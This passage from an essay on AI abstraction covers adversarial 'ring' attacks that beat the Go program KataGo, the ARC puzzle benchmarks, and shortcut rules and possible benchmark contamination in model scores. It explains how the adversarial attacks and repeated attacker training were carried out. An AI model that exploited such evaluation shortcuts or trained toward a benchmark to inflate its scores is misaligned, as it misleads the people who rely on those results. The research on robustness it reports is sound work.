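| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With only 50 games, the margin of error is more than ten points either way, so the difference between the last two rows could be luck, but the fall from 97% is too large to be. So search helps, but KataGo still lost most of the games even with ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

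The attacker plays badly. A novice on the research team beat it, and in more than 2,300 public games on the Go server KGS it earned a beginner's rank. So beginners beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the world's best players. Giving each player a single rating can't capture this circle, and KataGo's estimated rating depended on the assumption that such circles don't occur.

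### The ring of stones

In a typical game, the attacker builds a small clump of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a closed ring, which the researchers call a cyclic group. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker surrounds the ring from outside. A simplified final position looks like this, with KataGo as Black (B) and dots for empty points:

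```
·  W  W  W  W  W  ·
W  B  B  B  B  B  W
W  B  ·  W  W  B  W
W  B  W  W  W  B  W
W  B  W  W  W  B  W
W  B  B  B  B  B  W
·  W  W  W  W  W  ·
```

The empty point inside the ring is the last liberty of both the 16 black stones and the eight white stones inside. Whoever plays there first captures the other side's stones. If Black does, the ring gains enough room to live, but if White does, Black loses the entire ring and usually the game.

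In real games, both sides have more liberties left and the decision comes earlier. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo had until move 189 to save its ring, and they thought even someone who had played for only a few months might find the moves needed.

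Search is a weak remedy because it relies on the same faulty estimates. Until a line of play reaches the capture, the network rates the ring as safe, so the formula above directs little further search along that line. The attacker also learned to make the capture harder to foresee. In games against KataGo with 1,600 visits, KataGo's last chance came about six moves before it lost the ring; with ten million visits, it came about eight moves before. When the researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion, it still chose a losing move in all five.

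To test whether the ring was the cause, they broke it by changing the colour of one or two stones. This did not change the best move or which groups would live or die, and it barely changed the score. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

### A person wins without a computer

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, studied the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help against JBXKata005. Someone else had built this program from KataGo, and it was the strongest available on KGS at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

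The method also worked on other programs. Pelrine beat Leela Zero in six of nine games at 4,096 visits per move, according to the team's page *Human games*, and he also beat it at 100,000. Other people have since used rings against several leading programs. Pelrine's skill probably helped, because the player must hold enough of the rest of the board while setting the trap. He called the method "not completely trivial" but not very difficult to learn, in remarks from the Financial Times repeated in TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI*. Because a person can learn the trick and carry it out in varying positions, it cannot depend on one exact sequence of moves.

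### Three attempts at repair

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings, a share that later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker won none of 400 games against a version from May 2023 playing with search. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers against later versions (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). One of them, which builds a larger, oblong ring, beat the May 2024 version in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Training this attacker took about 9% as much computing as training KataGo.

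Another attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings. It induced the December 2023 version of KataGo to sacrifice two stones unnecessarily. KataGo then needed to recapture but couldn't, because Go forbids moves that recreate an earlier position. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but was much less effective above about a thousand visits.

Tseng and colleagues also trained KataGo and an attacker against each other over nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. Each new KataGo soon beat the attacker it had practised against in over 95% of games at 256 visits. But the attacker from the ninth round, which no version of KataGo had practised against, won 59% of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Two attackers from outside these rounds won more than 80% at 512 visits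 but only about 5% at 4,096. The training therefore made attacks harder but did not prevent them. All these attackers used rings, with variations that hardly matter to a human player.

The third repair replaced the network's architecture. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network may learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is alive, and that the rule fails on larger groups. For instance, information passed from stone to stone around a ring might return to its starting point, causing the network to count the same liberty twice. So Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which can pass information directly between distant parts of the board. It played at the level of top professionals and won two of three games against professionals. An attacker adapted to it still won 78%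 of games at 65,536 visits, again with rings. The transformer was weaker than KataGo and had only 16 layers, so a deeper one might do better, but the experiment makes it unlikely that convolution is the sole cause. Another group's hybrid of the two designs was more robust than a purely convolutional network, but it too was vulnerable.

Researchers do not appear to have published a successful repair since then, or a test of newer KataGo versions against newly trained attackers, so it is unknown whether today's program still has the weakness. KataGo remains a standard tool for ordinary positions. For example, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses it to estimate which player will end up owning each point.

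### A missing concept or a rare blind spot?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the best Go programs fail to represent the closed ring, a feature that amateurs learn easily. One could object that any fixed player of such a complex game must have weak spots, and that an opponent with a million practice games will find some. The passing trick and the sacrificed stones support the objection, since neither involves a ring. More search also corrected many of the errors. In ten decisive positions from games against an earlier attacker, KataGo had chosen a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of the ten.

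But the same shape keeps causing failures, which would be unexpected if they were only scattered blind spots. It affects programs built by different teams, a network with a different architecture and a version trained against nine attackers. The most direct evidence comes from a position on an 11-by-11 board in which Black is winning. The transformer, with 512 visits, gave White an 80% chance of winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 2%.

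KataGo seems to have a rule for life and death that works on most groups but goes wrong on rings. It could not beat professionals without judging ordinary groups well, and Wang and colleagues found parts of its network whose activity changes markedly when a ring closes, so "no concept of a living group" is too strong. In the terms of the key game, its φ treats two positions differently because of a detail that should make no difference, which is a narrower failure of abstraction.

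Human players count the ring's liberties as they would any other group's. Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur could defend against their ring attacks practically every time by capturing the stones inside first. But the comparison favours people, because the attackers were selected to beat programs. Nobody has trained an attacker on a million games against a person who forgets each game before the next. People may have blind spots that such an attacker would find.

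People have a clear advantage in learning from the failure. Someone who understands one ring can almost certainly handle the other variants. Between December 2022 and May 2024, KataGo trained on about 1.26 billion new positions. If 0.08% of them came from games that began with a ring, it trained on about a million such positions and still lost to the oblong ring. This is poor sample efficiency by human standards, even if the repair was deliberately mild, with only a small share of such games.

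### Strength on average and in the worst case

KataGo's average-case performance is its average chance of winning against the opponents it normally meets. Its worst-case performance is its lowest chance of winning against any opponent that someone could produce with a given amount of computing. Its average against people is close to 100%, but its results against the attacker put its worst case at 4,096 visits below 3%.

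Both figures can be true because rings are very rare in normal play. Suppose that one game in 100,000 contained a ring and KataGo lost every such game. Its average win rate would fall by only a thousandth of a percentage point, too little for an ordinary tournament to detect. But an attacker puts a ring in nearly every game, which makes W in the earlier inequality about 100,000. A low error rate in normal play then doesn't guarantee a low error rate against the attacker.

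For other systems that are strong on average, the consequences depend on whether anyone can search for their failures. Attackers will search for failures in an AI that guards a computer network. An AI that designs experiments has no such adversary, but its own choices can lead it to cases it misjudges. If it compares millions of candidate drugs and picks the one with the highest predicted benefit, it will tend to pick one whose benefit it overestimates, much as KataGo's own search led it to build the rings.

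## Grid puzzles that test abstraction

KataGo is far better at Go than any amateur, but an amateur needs much less practice than KataGo does to learn how to handle a ring of stones. François Chollet, then at Google, argued in 2019 that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, rather than the skills themselves, and he made a set of puzzles to measure that ability.

### Skill that developers can buy

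Chollet (2019) points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that playing chess well is evidence of a general ability to learn in a person, but not in a program. A person who plays well must have learned the game, and someone who can learn chess can learn many other things. A program's skill may come from what its programmers knew about chess, or from more practice than anyone could fit into a lifetime. Developers can increase its skill as much as they like in these ways without making it any better at learning.

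He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns priors (what it knows before it starts learning) and experience into skill at tasks that it has not met before. His full formula measures these quantities by the length of computer programs. In simplified form it is

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × D / (priors + experience)],

where D is the difficulty of generalising. D is zero if the simplest rule that fits the practice cases also solves the new ones. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, but the formula suggests how to compare two systems fairly. They should face the same range of tasks, start with similar priors and reach the same level of skill. The more intelligent system is then the one that needed less experience.

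Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure when the task is the whole aim. A user who wants a working program, for example, may care about the result, however much practice went into it. Learning efficiency matters when nobody knows the tasks in advance, and the research Amodei imagines consists largely of such tasks.

### A puzzle in three colours

Chollet made 1,000 puzzles by hand and called them the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, just over three on average, and has its own hidden rule that turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell of the result right. Chollet avoided generating the puzzles with a single program, because a developer who figured out how the program worked could solve them all.

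The puzzles assume only "core knowledge" so that people and machines can be compared fairly. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on that year's ARC contest, describes this knowledge as concepts that children typically acquire before the age of four. Solvers need to see touching cells of one colour as an object that persists when something covers part of it. They need to count and compare numbers up to about ten, and to recognise lines, symmetry, rotation, and the inside and outside of a shape. Some puzzles are easier if the solver sees a goal in them, such as a line turning at obstacles to reach a target. None requires language or facts about the world. Chollet grants that psychologists have not settled which knowledge is innate, so the list may be wrong in places.

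Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) discuss one of the smaller puzzles in *PotARCin*. The grids below follow its rule, with # for a grey cell and R, Y and G for red, yellow and green:

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
· · #     G G G      # · ·     R R R      · · #     ? ? ?
· # ·     Y Y Y      · # ·     Y Y Y      # · ·     ? ? ?
# · ·     R R R      # · ·     R R R      · # ·     ? ? ?
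```

In both examples, each row of the output has a single colour. The top row turns green in the first example and red in the second, so a row's place in the grid doesn't determine its colour. Those two rows differ only in the position of the grey cell, so the colour must depend on that. Grey on the left gives red, grey in the middle gives yellow and grey on the right gives green. This fits all six rows, so the answer to the test is a green row, a red row and a yellow row.

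A different rule also fits the examples. Another researcher's program for generating more grids for this puzzle uses wider rows, divides each into three regions and picks the colour by the region that contains the odd cell. A solver would have little reason to think of that rule. ARC therefore tests both whether a solver can find a rule and whether its inductive bias resembles a person's.

### From a fifth of the puzzles to nearly all of them

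Chollet expected progress on these puzzles to come from program search. A computer combines basic grid operations, such as reflecting a shape or finding the largest object, until it has a program that turns every example input into its output. It then runs that program on the test grid. The search is difficult because there are so many possible combinations. With 100 operations, there are 100 million four-step programs and ten billion five-step programs. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a three-month contest held in 2020. A program search of this kind won, but it solved only about a fifth of the hidden puzzles.

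The next large gain came from test-time training, which trains a neural network further on the puzzle it is about to answer. Three examples are too few for this, so the software makes more by rotating and reflecting the grids and swapping colours. It can also hide the output of one example and train the network to produce it from the others. After this short fine-tuning, the network answers the real test. The ARChitects, the team that won the 2024 contest, used this method with a language model and scored 53.5%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), but the grand prize required 85%.

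A preview version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, passed that mark in December 2024, though it did not qualify for the contest. It reached 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at an estimated $20,000. By 2026, better scores cost less than a dollar:

| Puzzles | System | Score | Cost per puzzle | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview, high computing (2024) | 88% | $20,000 | ARC Prize |
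| ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 98% | $0.52 | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 97.5% | not given here | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 98.5% | not given here | OpenAI |
| ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC, contest winner (2025) | 24% | $0.20 | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 37.6% | $2.20 | ARC Prize |

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contests, produces what it calls verified scores by testing commercial models itself on "semi-private" puzzles. It has never published these puzzles, but it has to send them to the companies' servers, so it relies on the companies not to keep them. It tests contest entries on a fully private set instead. Developers' own figures often come from the public puzzles, which may have entered the training data.

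ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025. Its designers removed puzzles that a brute-force search could solve and usually combined several rules in one puzzle. Early scores were close to zero, with eWeek listing 0.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Within about a year, models had passed at least one estimate of the human average. Google announced a verified score of 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, while ARC Prize's website lists the human average as 60%. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that it is unclear which puzzles the 60% figure covers.

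A human score of 100% is also cited, but it describes the combined results of a panel. Between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). If every tester had a 60% chance of solving each puzzle, at least two people in a panel of nine would solve it more than 99% of the time.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A solver can produce the right grid using a rule that the puzzle's designer didn't intend. To find out how often this happens, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to write down their rules. Their study, first titled *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, is now called *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. It uses ConceptARC, a set of deliberately easy puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside"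 or "same and different". When ConceptARC came out, people did far better on it than the best programs (*The ConceptARC Benchmark*, 2023).

The researchers gave all 480 test grids to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour. In the main comparison, the models could run Python code. The researchers compared the models' rules with rules written for an earlier study by people who saw the puzzles as pictures. Members of the team judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that fitted the examples, or wrong.

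In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects from a grid. Claude found this rule. Gemini instead proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This shortcut fits the examples, but the colour numbers are arbitrary labels, and Gemini's answer to the test was wrong.

| | Correct grids | Share of these with an unintended or wrong rule |
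|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 19% |
| People | 73% | 7% |

The human figure is uncertain because the rule was missing or too unclear to judge for about 19% of people's correct answers. Excluding these answers raises the human share to 9%. If all of their rules had been unintended or wrong, which is unlikely, the share would be 26%, about the same as for o3.

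The rule a model states may also differ from the process that produced its answer. In over 90% of the cases the team checked, the model's grid followed from its rule, so the rules are informative. But they are less stable than the scores. When each model tried 48 of the test grids three times, its rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.

People saw pictures and the models saw digits, so the comparison also mixes the difference between people and models with a difference in format. Nobody has tested whether people would find similar shortcuts in rows of digits. Beger and colleagues reply that they are challenging the assumption that a high score on the digit version demonstrates humanlike abstraction, and the comparison with people matters less for that purpose.

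When the models received pictures instead, o3's accuracy fell to 29% even with Python, and to 6% without it. Gemini and Claude stayed below 7% either way. Mitchell's *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) had already found that GPT-4 did worse with pictures than with text. But the picture scores understate how often the models found the intended abstraction, whereas the text scores overstate it. With Python, o3 wrote the intended rule for 40% of the picture puzzles, and Gemini did so for 24%, although it answered only 6% correctly. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, which makes an answer wrong even if the rule is right.

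A small follow-up tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on the public ARC puzzles. The team replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and &, which should make no difference. On ARC-AGI-1, the score fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to about 15%. Part of the score therefore depended on an irrelevant detail of the format. Beger and colleagues suspect that training on ARC puzzles has fitted the model to the usual digits. The symbols may also be harder for a language model to process for reasons unrelated to that training, for instance because its software merges some neighbouring symbols into one token.

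### Stricter tests of newer models

*PotARCin*, from September 2026, tests whether models that solve a puzzle can use its rule in other ways. The model has to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new input–output pairs obey it, invent a pair, repair a faulty pair and work backwards from an output to a possible input. On the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the right output grid 84–89% of the time. Gemini passed all five new tasks on 58% of puzzles, GPT-5.4 on 47% and Claude on 38%.

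Much of this drop is expected from combining the tasks. A model that passes each of five independent tasks 85% of the time passes all five only 44% of the time. To separate this effect from a real weakness, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every task and tested it on them again. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when it tried each of the five tasks once, and in 20.2% when it tried one task five times. Without the task of inventing a pair, the figures are 15.0% and 14.4%. The results are therefore little evidence that the model could use a rule in one way but not in another, and better evidence that it was unreliable, since it failed at least once in ten rounds on 15 of the 20 puzzles.

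The study also reports that when a model had written a correct program but failed another task, its wrong answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time. This is less bad than it sounds, because a wrong answer is unlikely to agree with a correct program, and the models did each task in a fresh session without access to their program.

The models passed all five tasks only 1–8% of the time on 50 new puzzles that the researchers made. This is the study's most striking result because the puzzles cannot have leaked, but it is hard to interpret because nobody tested people on the five tasks. The researchers checked only that at least one colleague could produce the output grid for each puzzle. Most of the models also ran at a low reasoning setting.

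Testing the same rule on many grids shows more directly whether a model is using the rule or a shortcut. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids. The best model tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

The model would have solved all ten grids in about 1% of puzzles if its success on each grid had been independent chance, and in about 63% if it had either fully grasped each rule or missed it entirely. The actual result lies between the two, so the model probably applied some rules reliably and others only in part. It did best on puzzles about the centre of a grid (83%) and worst on counting (33%) and on telling same from different (36%). Again, the new puzzles have no human score, and the study covers only open-weight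 models, not the strongest commercial ones.

The same study contains evidence that these models do form abstractions. Mondorf and colleagues recorded Qwen's internal activity after it read the examples and compared the patterns for different puzzles. In 73% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance, two puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, had more similar patterns than two that required different operations. The figure was still 72% when they compared only grids that looked alike. They caution that they have not shown that the model uses these patterns to find its answers.

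### Small programs built for the puzzles

Mondorf and his colleagues also trained a much smaller network, with 18 million weights, only on the examples from their new puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it got 18% of the test grids right. With 24, it got 77% right and solved 58% of the puzzles completely, more than any of the language models. Chollet warned about gaining skill this way, through more training data. The extra examples raised the score far above Qwen's, yet the network can do only these puzzles.

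Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports a larger gain of the same kind. The company, which sells IT services, trained a network with 75 million weights from scratch on ARC data. The network's vocabulary is only ten colours and four punctuation marks. By Cognizant's own measurement, one of the network's two best answers was right for about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Training and testing together took a little over four hours on a single graphics processor. The o3 preview had scored the same on a different set of puzzles, at $200 per puzzle.

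The engineers supplied much of what the network needed. The network receives each cell's row and column, so it does not have to discover that a grid has two dimensions. The training data include rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of the examples, so the network learns that these changes do not matter. The data also include the examples from the evaluation puzzles, though not the answers to their tests. The score drops to about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, so the method works much less well when puzzles combine several rules.

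In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, the programmers Nicky Case and Nora Danger describe AlexNot, which searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples and contains no neural network. It keeps and varies the most promising programs, guided by hand-written detectors for core knowledge. AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.3%), at $0.000035 each. Combined with the 2025 contest winner, it reached 31.5% on the contest's leaderboard.

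The paper concludes that symbolic reasoning alone can show some fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. It is equally plausible that people did part of the abstraction in advance by choosing which features the detectors should look for. But AlexNot's programs are readable, so anyone can check which rule produced an answer. This is hard to do with o3.

If a network that cannot read a sentence solves three quarters of the puzzles, such a score is not by itself evidence of general ability. One reply is that nobody built GPT-5.4 or Claude to solve grid puzzles. The same models also write software and answer questions about law, and tricks that work only on grids cannot explain those abilities. Cognizant similarly concedes that leading models have broader capabilities and were not trained only for ARC.

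This reply is right about the design of the models but understates their exposure to such puzzles. Developers reportedly trained both o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and GPT-5.2's trouble with symbols suggests that such practice affects how models perform. In Chollet's formula, two systems with the same skill can differ greatly in priors and experience, and companies do not publish those quantities for their models. A 98% score from a general model is therefore better evidence of abstraction than the same score from a specialist, but weaker evidence than that score from a person who has never seen such a puzzle.

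Chollet warned in 2019 that ARC might have "unforeseen vulnerabilities to unintelligent shortcuts". He suggested letting solvers request new test grids and get feedback on each answer until they reliably answered correctly, then scoring them by how much feedback they needed. This would measure learning more directly than a fixed set of examples. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, moves in that direction by replacing the grids with games whose rules the player has to discover.

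## Unfamiliar games without instructions

A player of ARC-AGI-3 sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. The controls are five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell, though a game may use only some of them. Nothing moves until the player acts. Nobody explains what the controls do or what counts as winning.

According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough for random play to solve occasionally, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. To make sure that players could not get past the first level by luck, the designers ran a program that made a million random moves and required that it solve none of the later levels. Like the earlier ARC puzzles, the games assume only core knowledge. They contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures. The key game would not qualify, because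 a player who recognises the drawing of a key can already guess what to do with it.

The foundation wants the games to test four abilities. Exploration means choosing actions for the information they yield. Modelling means turning observations into a world model that predicts what will happen next. Goal-setting means working out which situations are worth reaching. Planning and execution means finding a route to them and correcting it after a surprise. The earlier ARC puzzles tested mainly modelling, because their designer had chosen the examples. In ARC-AGI-3, players have to produce their own examples, using a move for each one.

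### Counting moves

A player's score depends on the number of moves. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI needs a actions, the AI's score for that level under the March rules was

S = min(1, (h / a)²).

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 20, S is (10/20)², or 25%. If the AI takes 100, S is 1%. Squaring the ratio heavily penalises trial and error, but thinking doesn't lower the score because only actions that reach the game count. The baseline came from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

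Later levels count for more. In the formula that Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gives, a game with n levels has the score

E = min(1 + 2 + … + k, 1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n),

where k is the number of levels completed and S is zero for the rest. Suppose that a model clears only the first level of a seven-level game and needs twice the baseline's moves. It gets 0.25/28, or about 0.9%. A total below 1% therefore means little more than some progress on the opening levels.

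Banwait's version, from November 2026, differs from the March rules in two ways. First, S is capped at 1.15, which a player reaches by using about 7% fewer moves than the baseline. A quick level can therefore make up for a slow one in the same game, but not for an unfinished one. Second, the baseline is an "upper-median" human, a more ordinary player than the second-best of ten, so h is larger. A player who takes twenty actions against a baseline of ten still scores 25%. But if the new baseline player needs 1.5 times as many moves as the old one, the same performance scores up to 2.25 times as high. That increase is far too small to explain the rise in scores during 2026.

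ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that "Humans score 100%", meaning that people solved every game, not that a typical person gets full marks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored about 48% on the public games.

### A bucket of paint

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation reviewed 160 of their runs to find out why they scored so low. The team wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare it with the models' moves and written reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

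The most common error was to notice what an action did without working out how it fitted into the game. In a game code-named cd82, the player has a container of paint and a target picture in the top left corner. By its fourth move, Opus had learned that one key rotates the container, and by its sixth that another pours the paint. It never combined the two facts into a plan to rotate the container correctly and then pour to match the target, and it scored zero.

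In the notation of the key game, the state includes the container's orientation o and the picture painted so far, c. Simplified, the two keys do this:

T((o, c), rotate) = (next orientation, c)  
T((o, c), pour) = (o, c with paint on the side that o selects)

Opus had worked out the first line and about half of the second. It had seen that pouring changes c, but it did not act on the fact that o determines where the paint goes. It also had not worked out the goal, which is not part of T.

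Other runs failed because the models mistook the game for a familiar one. GPT-5.5 took a game called ls20 for Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks. In a third kind of error, a model won a level using a wrong rule and then kept applying it. Opus won the first level of ka59 in 37 moves on the assumption that a click teleports the active character. That level could be won despite the mistake, but the next one required pushing and matching shapes, and Opus went on clicking targets.

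Opus tended to settle early on a wrong theory and stick to it, while GPT-5.5 often named the right theory but then kept considering alternatives. GPT-5.5's explanations may not match the reasoning behind its scored runs, because ARC Prize used a separate set-up to elicit them.

Some of these errors may have come from the format in which the models received the game. People see a picture, but the official set-up sends models each frame as text. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in several forms. It failed after 200 to 300 moves when given the grid as raw numbers, but needed only 12 to 24 moves when given a picture. It needed six when it also had a description of the shapes and permission to write Python, compared with about ten for the human baseline. Each form was tried once, on one level, so the results are weak evidence of how often the format causes errors. They also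 conflict with the results on ConceptARC, where o3 did far better with digits than with pictures.

### What the model may remember

Official scores, which come from games that the foundation has not published, rose quickly over the year:

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
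| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The blogger Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called the 7.8% score both scandalously bad and scandalously good, since it was far below what people manage but about 18 times GPT-5.5's score. OpenAI was puzzled by the result because the same model had solved an open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game.

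OpenAI blamed the harness, the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. GPT-5.6 Sol writes private reasoning before each move. The official harness deleted this reasoning after the move but kept the model's past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A frame has 4,096 cells, so the record had room for about 40 frames.

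OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction, which summarises old material when the record grows too long. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. In a game OpenAI used as an example, no leading model had got past the first level in the official runs, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

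The 38.3% can't be fairly compared with Opus 5's 30.2%, as headlines have done, because Opus 5 was tested on unpublished games, which are probably harder. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones.

Chollet responded in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that he rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, provided that the settings and the cost are clearly reported. He admitted that results become harder to compare when companies use different settings.

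An earlier experiment supports his distinction. With a harness that researchers had built by hand, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game they knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, The Decoder reported in March. The knowledge was in the harness, whereas retained reasoning contains nothing about a game until the model has played it.

In September, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long histories. The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% also differ in how much reasoning effort Astra used, so it is better to compare them row by row, with figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

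| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

Effort makes a large difference when the harness discards Astra's reasoning, but almost none when the harness keeps it. This is probably because Astra spends much of the extra effort working out again what it had already understood, as OpenAI had seen GPT-5.6 Sol do.

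The Provider Adapter score is better evidence of whether Astra can build a world model, because the Standard score also depends on how well Astra takes notes. A person who forgot her thoughts after every move and had only a notebook to go by would also play badly, but that wouldn't show that she couldn't form a model of the game.

Astra used fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels. But the scoring doesn't count computing, and the run that scored 99.9% cost almost $19,000. If that run played each of the 55 semi-private games once, it cost about $340 per game, and people usually finish a game in a few minutes.

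### Practice on the same kind of game

Even if the test games are unpublished, developers can train on thousands of similar ones. The foundation suspects that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3 used ARC's own mapping of digits to colours when it was given a puzzle as bare digits with no mention of ARC.

Opus 5 raised the same suspicion, because Anthropic developed it after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports Guanghan Ning's test of the model on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Fable 5, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined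 rules in a less familiar way.

Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on the genre. Greg Kamradt of the foundation replied that one weak game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 had beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games too. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, but by far less than on ARC-AGI-3. Neither man could say what Anthropic had trained on. The episode suggests that a gain on ARC-AGI-3 overstates the gain on unfamiliar games in general, though it doesn't suggest that there was none. The same question applies to Astra, which came out later.

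### World models written as code

The models that succeeded at these games often wrote the rules down as they played. These written rules differ from a world model that forms inside a network or one that engineers build as a separate part. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, with logical rules for the mechanics and its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. Opus 5 had already translated some games into algebra, including equations for reflections.

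Several research groups require their agents to write an executable world model, a Python program for T, which computes the next frame from the current state and an action. The agent can then test the program on past moves and use it to search for a winning sequence without making a move in the real game.

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) also uses the records to decide what to explore. In a game without chance, the same action in the same state must always have the same result. If clicking a blue tile sometimes changes it and sometimes doesn't, the agent's description of the state is missing something. The agent therefore counts the outcomes for each type of object, action and context, and scores their uncertainty from 0 to 1. With two possible outcomes, five of each gives an uncertainty of 1. Ten identical outcomes still give about 0.41, because ten is a small sample, and a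 hundred give about 0.08. The agent explores where the outcomes are mixed or it has few observations.

With this system, Opus 4.8 scored 78.4% on the public games, and its score was 20 points lower without the uncertainty measure. The paper gives 1.5% as the score of Opus 4.8 alone. That is also the model's official score on unpublished games, so the comparison may mix easier games with harder ones.

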